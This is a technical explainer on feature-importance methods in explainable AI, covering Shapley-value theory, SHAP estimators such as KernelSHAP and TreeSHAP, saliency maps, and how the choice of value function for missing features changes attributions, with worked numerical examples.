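# Feature-importance explanations: SHAP and related methods, saliency maps and highlighted words

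## What a feature-importance explanation is

A feature-importance explanation gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. The parts are columns if the input is a row of a table, pixels if it is a photograph, and words if it is a text. These explanations belong to explainable AI, the field concerned with making models understandable when their inner workings are too large or complex to read directly.

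For data in a table, the explanation is usually shown as a bar chart. Suppose a lender's model puts one applicant's chance of default at 25%, while its average over past applicants is 10%. The chart might have bars of +12 percentage points for missed payments, +6 for existing debt and −3 for long employment. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a real example from the Titanic's passenger list. A simple statistical model put one woman's chance of survival at 67%, against 32% for passengers in general. Her sex was the only feature that raised the figure. Her third-class ticket lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

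For a photograph, the display is a heat map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and computed one number for each pixel of a photograph. They arranged the numbers into a saliency map, a picture with the same rows and columns as the photograph.

For a text, the display colours words according to the verdict they support. In a film review, "dull" might appear in one colour and "moving" in another. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows newsgroup posts that a classifier sorted into "Christianity" and "Atheism", with words that counted towards "Christianity" in green and words that counted towards "Atheism" in magenta. The words that influenced the classification included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

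### The basic terms

A feature is one unit of the input that receives a number, and whoever builds the explanation chooses the unit. Simonyan and colleagues scored single pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues scored patches of similar neighbouring pixels, because a person can take in ten patches more easily than a hundred thousand pixels. The choice of unit limits what an explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of present and absent patches cannot show that a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

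A feature's attribution, or score, is the number that a method gives it for one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attributions relative to a baseline, the input (or set of inputs) against which the method compares the prediction. They argue that people also assign blame by imagining the cause absent and comparing outcomes. For an image network, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. In the loan example, the baseline is the pool of past applicants, and a different pool would give a different explanation. If the average among approved applicants were 5%, using them as the baseline would leave 20 percentage points to divide among the features instead of 15.

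Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. For a model F, an input x with n features and a baseline x′, it reads

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

The loan chart has this property, since 12 + 6 − 3 = 15 and 25 − 10 = 15. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls the same property local accuracy. It matters most when someone uses the model's output as a quantity, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an insurance premium estimated from credit data. The saliency maps of 2013 lack this property because their numbers are slopes, and the sum of those slopes has no particular meaning.

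Several common methods come from game theory and use its terms. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to a game's payoff, over all orders in which the players can join. SHAP values are Shapley values with the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A coalition is a subset of features that the method treats as present, with the others treated as missing. The value function defines the model's output when only a given coalition is present. Few models can run with many features missing, so the value function usually fills in the missing values from the baseline. The result may be an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey patches in it.

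Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first number sets the minimum. The Shapley value gives each number one half, because neither can raise the minimum unless the other rises too. Both methods satisfy completeness, and the researchers concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

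### One prediction or many

All the examples so far are local because each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) makes the same distinction between "individualized" and "global" importance. The common way to get a global explanation from local ones is to compute SHAP values for every row, drop the signs and take the average for each feature. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount would average out to zero.

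An average of this kind hides rare but large effects. Suppose a column adds 40 percentage points to the predicted risk of one person in a hundred and nothing for everybody else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.4 points, so it ranks below a column that shifts every prediction by one point. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that, in a mortality model fitted to a US national health survey, some features with low global importance were among the most important for particular people. A lender who checks only the global chart can therefore miss the column that decided one applicant's case. Generalizing from one prediction can also mislead, because an explanation that is faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn. To give a global view, they pick a small, varied set of predictions and show the explanation of each.

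### Three questions behind one score

People may read the same bar in a chart or bright patch in a saliency map as an answer to different questions: what the model used, what would change its output, or what is related to the outcome in the world.

When features are correlated, whether a feature counts as used by the model depends on the value function. Suppose that income and postcode are correlated among a lender's applicants, and that the model uses only income. If the value function fills in a missing income with values from all applicants, the postcode scores zero. If it fills in incomes typical of the applicant's postcode, knowing the postcode shifts the expected prediction, so the postcode gets a nonzero score even though the model never uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the first kind of score "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and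 argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the link between a model and its Shapley game as a source of controversy.

A feature's importance score does not show whether changing that feature alone would change the output, as an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrates. A rule outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and here both are. Before the inputs are known, three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the expected output is 3/4. Knowing that either input is 1 makes the output certain, and the two inputs share the remaining 1/4 equally, scoring 1/8 each. Yet changing only one input leaves the output at 1. Similarly, if a lender refuses an applicant on two grounds, each sufficient, both grounds get a positive score, but resolving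 only one still leads to refusal.

Scores based on slopes can go wrong in the other direction. Simonyan and colleagues read their maps as showing which pixels need the least change to move the class score most, so the maps describe small changes from the present image. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a model with one input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the score is too, even though the entire output of 1 is due to that input and setting the input back to 0 would return the output to 0.

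An attribution describes a model, and a model can rely on accidental patterns in its data that don't hold in the world. In the training data used by Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of posts, and 99% of those posts were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier used the word, although it has no such link to the class outside that dataset. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts from the same source but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. Even a relation that holds up on new data need not be causal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely.

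### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how well the attributions reflect what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing they look to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two apart and illustrate why with a fictional system that displays a heat map over the words of a text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the maps with real words more convincing, trust those answers more, and so do better at their task. The maps are useful, and plausible when the answer is correct, but by design they contain no information about how the model reached any answer. The example shows that an explanation can help people without being faithful.

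An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. A faithful map for this classifier highlights the background, which looks like an error to anyone who expects to see ears and a muzzle highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether the map was right would already understand the model. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction of reoffending.

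Researchers do not quite agree on what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg say it should be faithful to the model's reasoning process. Sundararajan and colleagues consider only input-output behaviour, requiring that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. The two views coincide if models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way, a strong assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath much of the literature. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of pass or fail. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness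 an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Stability is how little the attributions change when something irrelevant changes, such as the method's random seed or a constant added to every input that doesn't affect the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg derive one version of stability from the idea of faithfulness, in which a model that treats two similar inputs alike should have similar explanations for them. Failing such a check counts against a method, but passing proves little, because a method that always highlights the centre of a photograph would also pass.

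### Where the methods came from

The oldest part is the game theory, which dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley introduced his value (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying the idea to single predictions. An exact calculation must include every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so their 2010 paper also offered an approximation by sampling. Work on images began separately. Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps in 2013 and noted that Baehrens and others had applied a similar technique to another kind of classifier in 2010.

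In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction of any classifier. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature effects. They also showed that, for a given treatment of missing features, only Shapley values give this sum three properties they considered desirable, including completeness. They named the result SHAP. Integrated Gradients, also from 2017, adds up slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, and its mathematics matches a rule for sharing costs that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Of the 105 works that Sarpong and Commey analysed for their survey, 56 introduce a method. Their central claim is that all of these methods make assumptions, which should be reported beside any heat map or ranking.

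Those assumptions enter at different steps of the work. An analyst first computes the scores, with SHAP or an alternative such as LIME or gradients, and has to decide what stands in for a missing feature. The analyst then displays the scores as a heat map over an image or as colour on words. Next, the analyst has to test the scores by removing the features they rank highest, trying the method on models whose workings are known, and checking whether the scores stay similar after a rerun, a retrained model or a change of method. The analyst can only then decide what conclusions the scores support and find out whether the display helps the people who look at it.

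## Computing SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation of a prediction as a small model of its own. This model has one switch for each feature, set to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is missing. Its output is a constant plus the scores of the features whose switches are on:

g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ.

The constant a₀, or base value, is the output when every feature is missing. A separate rule converts a setting of the switches into an input that the original model can process. For a text, the rule might set the count of a missing word to zero. For a photograph, it might fill a missing patch with the average of the pixels around it.

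The earlier methods of this form are LIME, three ways of estimating Shapley values, and two methods that pass scores backwards through a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Because these methods can give different scores for the same prediction, Lundberg and Lee name three properties that the scores should have.

Local accuracy is the same property as completeness. With every switch on, the small model's output equals the real prediction. Missingness means that a feature already absent from the input, such as a field that an applicant left blank, gets a score of zero. Consistency applies when the model changes. Suppose a lender retrains its model, and missed payments now raise the predicted risk by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Then the score for missed payments must not fall.

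Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties needs one more condition, symmetry, which is explained below.

### The formula

Let v(S) be the output that the value function gives for coalition S. The score of feature i is

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

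The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the members of S can join in |S|! orders and the features after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three features, the share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

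The formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem attaches these weights to the wrong coalitions, and for the full coalition it contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a correctly indexed version.

### Two examples worked by hand

Lundberg and Lee's first example is a model that computes a sickness score. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, adding fever first raises the score by 5, and adding cough then lowers it by 3. In the other order, cough raises the score by 5 and fever lowers it by 3. Each symptom's SHAP value is the average of its two contributions, (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

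The importance scores would still be 1 and 1 if either symptom alone gave a sickness score of 100. A higher output for a single symptom raises that symptom's contribution when it is added first, but lowers it by the same amount when it is added second. The two importance scores therefore don't show that either symptom alone produces a higher output than both together.

In the other example, three men answer quiz questions, and the group receives one dollar for each question its top scorer gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the payout is $5. The first man's share works out as follows.

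| Men already in the group | Payout without him | Payout with him | He adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/3 |
| The man with 4 | 0 + 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| The man with 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3. The man with 4 correct answers adds $4 if he joins before the man with 5 and nothing otherwise. He comes earlier in half of the orders, so his share is $2. The man with no correct answers never adds anything and gets $0.

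Lundberg and Lee gave both problems to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirty people divided the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 divided the money among the men. The most common answers agreed much more closely with the scores from SHAP than with those from LIME or DeepLIFT. This result, which measures what this report calls plausibility, is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit in two very small problems. It is weaker evidence about explanations of large models, where nobody knows the right division in advance. Using only the most common answer also hides how much the participants disagreed.

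### What the uniqueness depends on

The theorem determines a unique set of scores only for a given value function. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, and they usually simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent when filling in the missing ones. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) called the resulting scores "expectation Shapley values". A different rule for missing features gives a different value function, which has its own unique set of scores, as in the earlier example of income and postcode.

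Uniqueness also requires symmetry, which means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition must get the same score. The sickness example shows that symmetry doesn't follow from the other conditions, though Lundberg and Lee left it out because they believed it did. Suppose a method always adds fever first. Fever then scores 5 and cough scores −3, which add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. Consistency holds too, because each score is a single change in output, which can't fall if a new model makes every such change at least as large. But the two symptoms get different scores even though they play identical roles.

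*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment published online, proves the general result that any weighted average over joining orders satisfies the theorem's conditions. It traces the mistake to a line of the proof that holds only if the features' names cannot matter. Van Batenburg also gives a counterexample and proves that the theorem is correct once symmetry is added to its conditions.

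Unequal weights can be reasonable. The online comment describes a health worker with no cough, a fever and a positive swab test, whose estimated chance of having COVID-19 rises from 10% to 98% once all three facts are known. With equal weights, the fever's score is about 7 percentage points. But people usually check for fever before they take a swab, and in the orders where the swab comes last, the fever adds 10 points. Equal weighting is a sensible default when nothing is known about the order, but the three properties alone don't require it.

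### Why exact computation is expensive

The formula gives weight to each of the 2ⁿ coalitions that n features can form. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, 20 form about a million, and 30 form about a billion. Skipping coalitions is risky when the analyst doesn't know how the model works, because the output could change sharply for one of the skipped coalitions.

If the value function averages over 100 rows of background data, evaluating even one coalition means running the model 100 times. An analyst can avoid the full computation by estimating the scores from a sample of coalitions, which works for any model, or by using the known structure of a particular kind of model to compute or approximate the sum directly.

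### Permutation sampling

The simplest way to estimate SHAP values follows their definition. The analyst draws a random order of the features, starts with all of them missing and adds them one at a time, recording each change in the model's output. After repeating this for many random orders, the analyst averages the changes for each feature.

One order takes about n evaluations of the value function. The changes within each order satisfy completeness, so the averages do too, however few orders the analyst draws. The method works for models of any form, but it converges slowly, because halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the sickness example, a single order gives either 5 and −3 or −3 and 5, both far from the correct 1 and 1. Adding the reversed order removes the error in this case, and many implementations sample each order together with its reverse for this reason.

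### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, finds all the scores at once by regression. It has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. Evaluate the value function for each one.
3. Fit the additive model g to these outputs by weighted least squares, requiring it to match exactly when all features are missing and when all are present.
4. Read off the coefficients as the scores.

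The weight of a coalition with s of the n features is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For four features, the weights are 1/4 for a coalition of one, 1/8 for a coalition of two and 1/4 for a coalition of three. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone or when almost everything else is present. For the empty and full coalitions the weight is infinite, which is why the fit has to match them exactly.

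With these weights, a regression on all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. LIME also uses a weighted regression, but Lundberg and Lee show that its usual weights do not give Shapley values.

The sickness example shows that the additive model need not fit well for the scores to be exact. The two scores must add up to 2, and the regression penalizes each score's distance from 5, so the best fit is 1 and 1. The fitted model is wrong by 4 for a patient with only one symptom, but its coefficients are the exact Shapley values. The poor fit becomes a problem when the analyst evaluates only a sample of the coalitions, because the estimates then depend on which ones are sampled.

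Running the model usually takes up most of KernelSHAP's computing time. The regression takes additional time, which grows linearly with the number of sampled coalitions and quadratically with the number of features. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, and in its original form it fills in missing features as if they were independent of the present ones.

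Lundberg and Lee (2017) tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that uses all 10 of its features and one that uses only 3 of its 100. They repeated the estimate 200 times for each number of model calls. KernelSHAP needed fewer calls than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy, particularly when they added a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The comparison covers only one feature of one prediction for each tree.

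A better comparison accounts for the number of model evaluations each sample requires. In an example with ten features, *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, found much smaller standard errors for permutation sampling than for KernelSHAP after the same number of samples. But an order and its reverse require 20 evaluations, while a pair of coalitions for KernelSHAP requires two. The study therefore prefers KernelSHAP when evaluating the model takes up most of the computation.

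### Why paired coalitions help

Paired sampling means evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Practitioners knew for years that it made KernelSHAP more accurate, but they had no general explanation. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, provide one. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign:

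odd part of v(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2.

The Shapley values provably depend only on the odd part. In the sickness example, fever alone and cough alone are complements with the same output, 5, so the odd part is zero for each. The odd part is 1 when both symptoms are present and −1 when neither is. The 5s belong entirely to the even part, so replacing them with 100s leaves the scores unchanged. Pairing removes the noise that the even part would otherwise add to the regression, because it lets the regression separate the two parts.

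Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Their own method adds terms for groups of three or more. It is more accurate, but the regression soon becomes very large because 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Shortcuts for linear models and trees

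For a linear model, the scores need no sampling. If the model multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b, then, with features treated as independent,

aᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ),

and the base value is the mean prediction. Suppose an insurer charges $100 plus $20 for each past claim, and the average driver has made half a claim. The mean premium is $110. A driver with two claims pays $140, and the score for claims is 20 × 1.5 = $30, which is the difference. Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models prints the constant b as the base value. In this example that would give 100 + 30 = $130, which is not the driver's premium. Elsewhere in the same paper, they correctly describe the base value as the expected prediction.

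*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* describes TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. One example is a tree fitted to 100 past loan applicants. It first splits them by whether they have missed payments, and predicts a 5% risk of default for the 80 who have not. It then splits the other 20 by debt, and predicts 15% for the 10 with low debt and 45% for the 10 with high debt.

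Consider an applicant with missed payments and high debt. When a feature is present, the calculation follows the applicant's own branch. When it is missing, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the number of past applicants on each side. This gives the following value function:

- neither feature present: 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 45 = 10%
- only missed payments present: 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 45 = 30%
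- only debt present: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 45 = 13%
- both present: 45%

Missed payments raise the prediction by 20 points when added first and 32 when added second, so their score is the average, 26. Debt raises it by 3 points when added first and 15 when added second, so its score is 9. The two scores sum to 35, the difference in points between 10% and 45%.

TreeSHAP gets the same result without evaluating each coalition separately. In any coalition, a leaf's share of the prediction is a product with one factor for each feature tested on the path to that leaf, so other features have no effect on it. As the algorithm moves down a path, it keeps a running total for each coalition size rather than for each coalition. At the leaf, it uses these totals to calculate the leaf's contribution to the score of each feature on the path. It then sums the contributions over all leaves and trees.

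The number of elementary steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, it is on the order of 230,000, regardless of how many columns the table has. More recent methods replace the running totals with numerical integration. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, explain that the Shapley value of such a product is the integral of a polynomial, which a standard integration rule computes exactly with about half as many points as there are features.

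"Exact" means exact for the chosen value function. The tree above uses the counts of past applicants at each split. Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, fills in missing features from a set of background rows, so its scores can differ.

Other kinds of model allow similar shortcuts. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers models such as support vector machines when they measure the similarity between two inputs as a product of one term per feature. Its exact calculation took just over two seconds per prediction on average, while methods that sampled only 500 coalitions took around 30 seconds.

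### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. A network is a chain of simple operations, and the Shapley values of each operation are easy to compute on their own. Deep SHAP combines them in one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and record the values at every step.
2. For each simple operation, divide the Shapley value of each of its inputs by the difference between that input's present value and its baseline value. The result, called a multiplier, is the effect per unit of change.
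3. Multiply and add the multipliers backwards through the network, as in the chain rule of calculus.
4. Multiply each feature's total multiplier by its difference from the baseline.

The method takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards once for each baseline, and the number of features barely affects this. Explaining an operation that outputs the largest of several numbers is the same problem as dividing the quiz money. Lundberg and Lee give a separate procedure for it that sorts the numbers first. The work grows with the square of how many numbers there are, instead of doubling with each one added.

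Deep SHAP assumes that the features are independent and that the network behaves linearly between its simple operations. The resulting error can appear even in a single unit, such as one that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1), the sum rises from −1 to 3 and the output rises from 0 to 3. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in the sum, or 3/4, so Deep SHAP gives the two features scores of 2.25 and 0.75. The true Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5, because the second feature adds 0 when it is introduced first and 1 when it is introduced second. Both pairs add up to 3, so a check of completeness would not reveal the error. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate over many layers.

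### Newer estimators and their error

For a model without a usable structure, sampling is the only general option, and several recent estimators need far fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP. Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples every coalition size equally often. It is provably accurate with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Regression MSR, from 2025, fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs, computes the trees' exact Shapley values and then corrects for the trees' fitting error.

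Two methods from 2026 build on the result about odd and even parts. OddSHAP fits a polynomial to the odd part alone and uses decision trees to select which terms to include. After each pair of coalitions, ShapleyOG updates a statistical model of the value function and picks the next pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the scores.

Rundel and colleagues compared these methods on 15 tasks, explaining 30 predictions in each. They report the squared error of the scores divided by the squared size of the true scores, so an error of 1% means the estimates are off by about a tenth of the size of the true scores. The table gives this error for six of the tasks after 1,024 evaluated coalitions.

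| Task (number of features) | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP | ShapleyOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires, table (13) | 1.9% | 19% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Film review, words (14) | 0.54% | 2.5% | 0.26% | 0.18% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| Real estate, table (15) | 0.72% | 0.77% | 0.12% | 0.043% | 0.029% | 0.015% |
| Photograph, patches (16) | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.89% | 0.40% | 0.37% | 0.16% |
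| Bankruptcy, table (64) | 10% | 2.6% | 0.28% | 4.4% | 0.20% | 0.050% |
| Crime, table (101) | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.38% | 4.5% | 0.33% | 0.074% |

The newer methods improve on KernelSHAP most for inputs with many features. In the bankruptcy task, the error was about a third of the size of the scores for KernelSHAP, about a twentieth for Leverage SHAP and about a fiftieth for ShapleyOG. Leverage SHAP was slightly more accurate there with 256 coalitions than KernelSHAP was with 4,096. On the film reviews, the newer methods reduced the squared error only by a factor of two or three. In the forest fires task, KernelSHAP did about as well as the best newer method.

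At 1,024 coalitions, KernelSHAP also did better than permutation sampling on all ten tasks with 20 features or fewer, but did worse on all five with 64 or more. Lundberg and Lee's finding that KernelSHAP needs fewer model calls therefore doesn't hold for every large input.

Rundel and colleagues ran KernelSHAP without paired sampling, while Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG all used it. Some of the gap is therefore due to pairing, which an analyst can add to KernelSHAP without extra computation. Witter, a co-author of the comparison, helped develop all four newer methods in the table, so an independent test would be valuable. In the OddSHAP paper's benchmark, which omits KernelSHAP, OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on all eight tasks at about 100 evaluations per feature. Regression MSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on the text and image tasks.

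Choosing coalitions carefully adds to the time spent evaluating them. ShapleyOG needs less than a minute of extra computation for up to 1,024 coalitions and about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger tasks. Its predecessor, ShaplEIG, took up to 23 hours for a single run of 2,048 coalitions. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG if each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG had the lowest average error for the same total time when each took 0.1 seconds or more.

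Rundel and colleagues could measure these errors because they knew the exact scores. An analyst who runs KernelSHAP once gets no indication of how far off the scores are. Repeating the run shows how much the scores vary, but it multiplies the computing time. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds that provably contain each Shapley value and narrows them until they meet, if time allows. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP could not match its accuracy within the available memory. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster, but 100 repetitions at the largest feasible sample size took about two to six minutes, depending on the dataset.

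## Choosing what stands in for a missing feature

Few models can run with features missing, so the value function has to substitute values for them. An analyst could avoid this by training a separate model on each coalition of features, but the scores would then describe the whole collection of models instead of the one in use. The choice of substitute values can change a feature's score from zero to a large number, or from positive to negative.

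### Three value functions

Let F be the model, x the input to explain, S the coalition and R the remaining features, which are missing. The simplest choice is a single baseline x′, which supplies all the missing values:

v(S) = F(x_S, x′_R).

The marginal value function uses many rows of data. It puts the present features' values into each row and averages the predictions:

v(S) = average of F(x_S, X_R) over all rows X.

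The conditional value function averages over only those rows that match the input on the present features:

v(S) = average of F(X) over the rows X with X_S = x_S.

Suppose a lender wants to explain a decision about a 19-year-old, and age is the only feature present. The marginal calculation sets age to 19 in every past applicant's row, including rows with a pension and 40 years of employment, and averages the predictions. The conditional calculation averages the predictions only for past applicants who were 19. The two results are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

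*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that marginal scores are the average of the single-baseline scores over all the rows. It also shows that the scores can depend on whether the rows stay whole. For example, suppose a model multiplies two features, each 0 or 1, which are always equal in the data and are 1 half the time. Whole rows give an average output of 0.5. If the analyst draws each feature separately, half of the pairs are mismatched and the average falls to 0.25. The scores for the input (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

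Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional function "observational" or "on-manifold". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), however, uses "interventional" for a rule that gives the missing features the values they would take, according to a causal diagram, if someone set the values of the present ones. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a rule of this kind, which requires knowing how the features affect one another.

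Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. Their shortcut of treating the features as independent gives the marginal one, and if the model is also linear, a single baseline made of each feature's mean is enough. Software can therefore compute any of these three quantities under the name SHAP. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal value function by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The older version, which weights branches by the number of training rows, isn't truly conditional either. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra credit going to the most predictive feature because trees tend to split on it first.

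### A worked example

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 0.5.

The value functions differ when only x₂ is present. The marginal calculation sets x₁ to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives 0.5. In the conditional calculation, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, which gives 1. The marginal scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

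A second model, x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), makes the same predictions as the first on every real row, because the two features are always equal in the data and the added term is therefore zero. But the marginal calculation also uses the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the second model outputs 11 and −10.

| Features present | x₁, marginal | x₁, conditional | x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), marginal | x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), conditional |
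|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0 | 0.25 | −5 | 0.25 |

Every pair of scores adds up to 0.5, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. The conditional scores are the same for both models because they depend only on predictions for rows that can occur. The marginal scores show that the formulas differ, but the values 5.5 and −5 come from two rows that never occur.

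### Credit for features the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal scores by treating the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. Someone who types a new value into one field leaves the other fields as they were, even if the corresponding quantities move together in the world. The missing features should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, whatever values the present ones have. In the notation of causal inference, this is

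E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_R)],

where Y is the model's output and "do" means setting a value by hand instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument needs no knowledge of how the features cause one another. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right quantity all along, and attempts to bring it closer to their definition make it worse.

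Sundararajan and Najmi also object to crediting unused features. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still had nonzero conditional scores. If an auditor has required a lender to leave a feature out, such a score could make it look as if the lender used it anyway.

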